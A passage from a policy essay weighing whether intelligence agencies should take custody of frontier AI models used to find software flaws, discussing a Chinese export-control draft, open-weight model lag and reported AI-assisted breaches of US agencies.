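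The draft is narrower than the American order of June in one respect. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website or app. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so it would do little about K3.1 Pro's weights, which are public. A later model might need a licence before its maker could publish it, though the draft calls for a simpler procedure for open-source exports.

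All this gives the Chinese state custody of what models find, at least for flaws in a company's own products, and possibly some power to restrict where the tools go. It doesn't give the state custody of the models themselves, because no government can have custody of a model that anyone may download. The first look that the NSA reportedly wants at AI companies' encryption findings would likewise cover what models find rather than the models themselves.

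China could still hold other models in secret. Moonshot trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts and has not released it. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support intelligence work, so an intelligence agency would have grounds to ask for the uncut version. Judging by Moonshot's scores, the agency would gain little from it. A model the agency trained itself would be more valuable, and the public would probably not hear of it.

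Bosch (2026) reports in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* that US officials believe hackers who may work for China used an AI system called ARTEX in recent break-ins involving the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Chinese groups have also used American models, but a company can close their accounts, whereas it can't recall a model that hackers have downloaded.

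### Is a short lead worth seizing?

One could conclude from these figures that custody is pointless. An agency could spend a lot of money and lose goodwill by taking a model, and within about five months a Chinese company might publish one that was nearly as good. In the meantime, defenders would lose a tool they need. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when organisations with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get similar models without safeguards. If an agency had kept Mythos Preview to itself from April, the Glasswing partners would not have found their first 10,000 serious flaws with it, and K3.1 Pro would still have reached attackers in November.

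The opposite conclusion is that a short lead matters more, because an agency has to use it before it disappears. Some gains outlast the lead. A team that uses a better model to break into a ministry in March may still be reading the ministry's mail in December, when its defenders have an equally good model. The best closed models can also do things that open ones cannot. Astra broke into the network that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had failed to breach, and well-secured networks are the ones spies most want to enter. AISI expects open-weight models to reach the skill of today's best closed models during 2027. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, even three months of such an advantage could matter a great deal.

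That is a good reason to get the best model early, but an agency can do so as a customer or a tester. The NSA had Mythos Preview while most of the world did not, and OpenAI has sold Astra since September. Custody would also let the agency keep the model from everyone else. An agency that breaks into Windows computers would benefit from a few months in which Microsoft could not search its own code with the model. For the United States as a whole, this would usually do more harm than good, because American government departments, banks and hospitals run Windows too, and open-weight models that could find the same flaws would soon be available.

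The bargain could look better in the weeks before a war, when an agency might need particular flaws to stay unpatched and most organisations would not have time to install patches anyway. It would look better in peacetime only if the lag were much longer. With a six-month lag, an agency that wanted a permanent lead would have to take over new models about twice a year, from every American company that had one.
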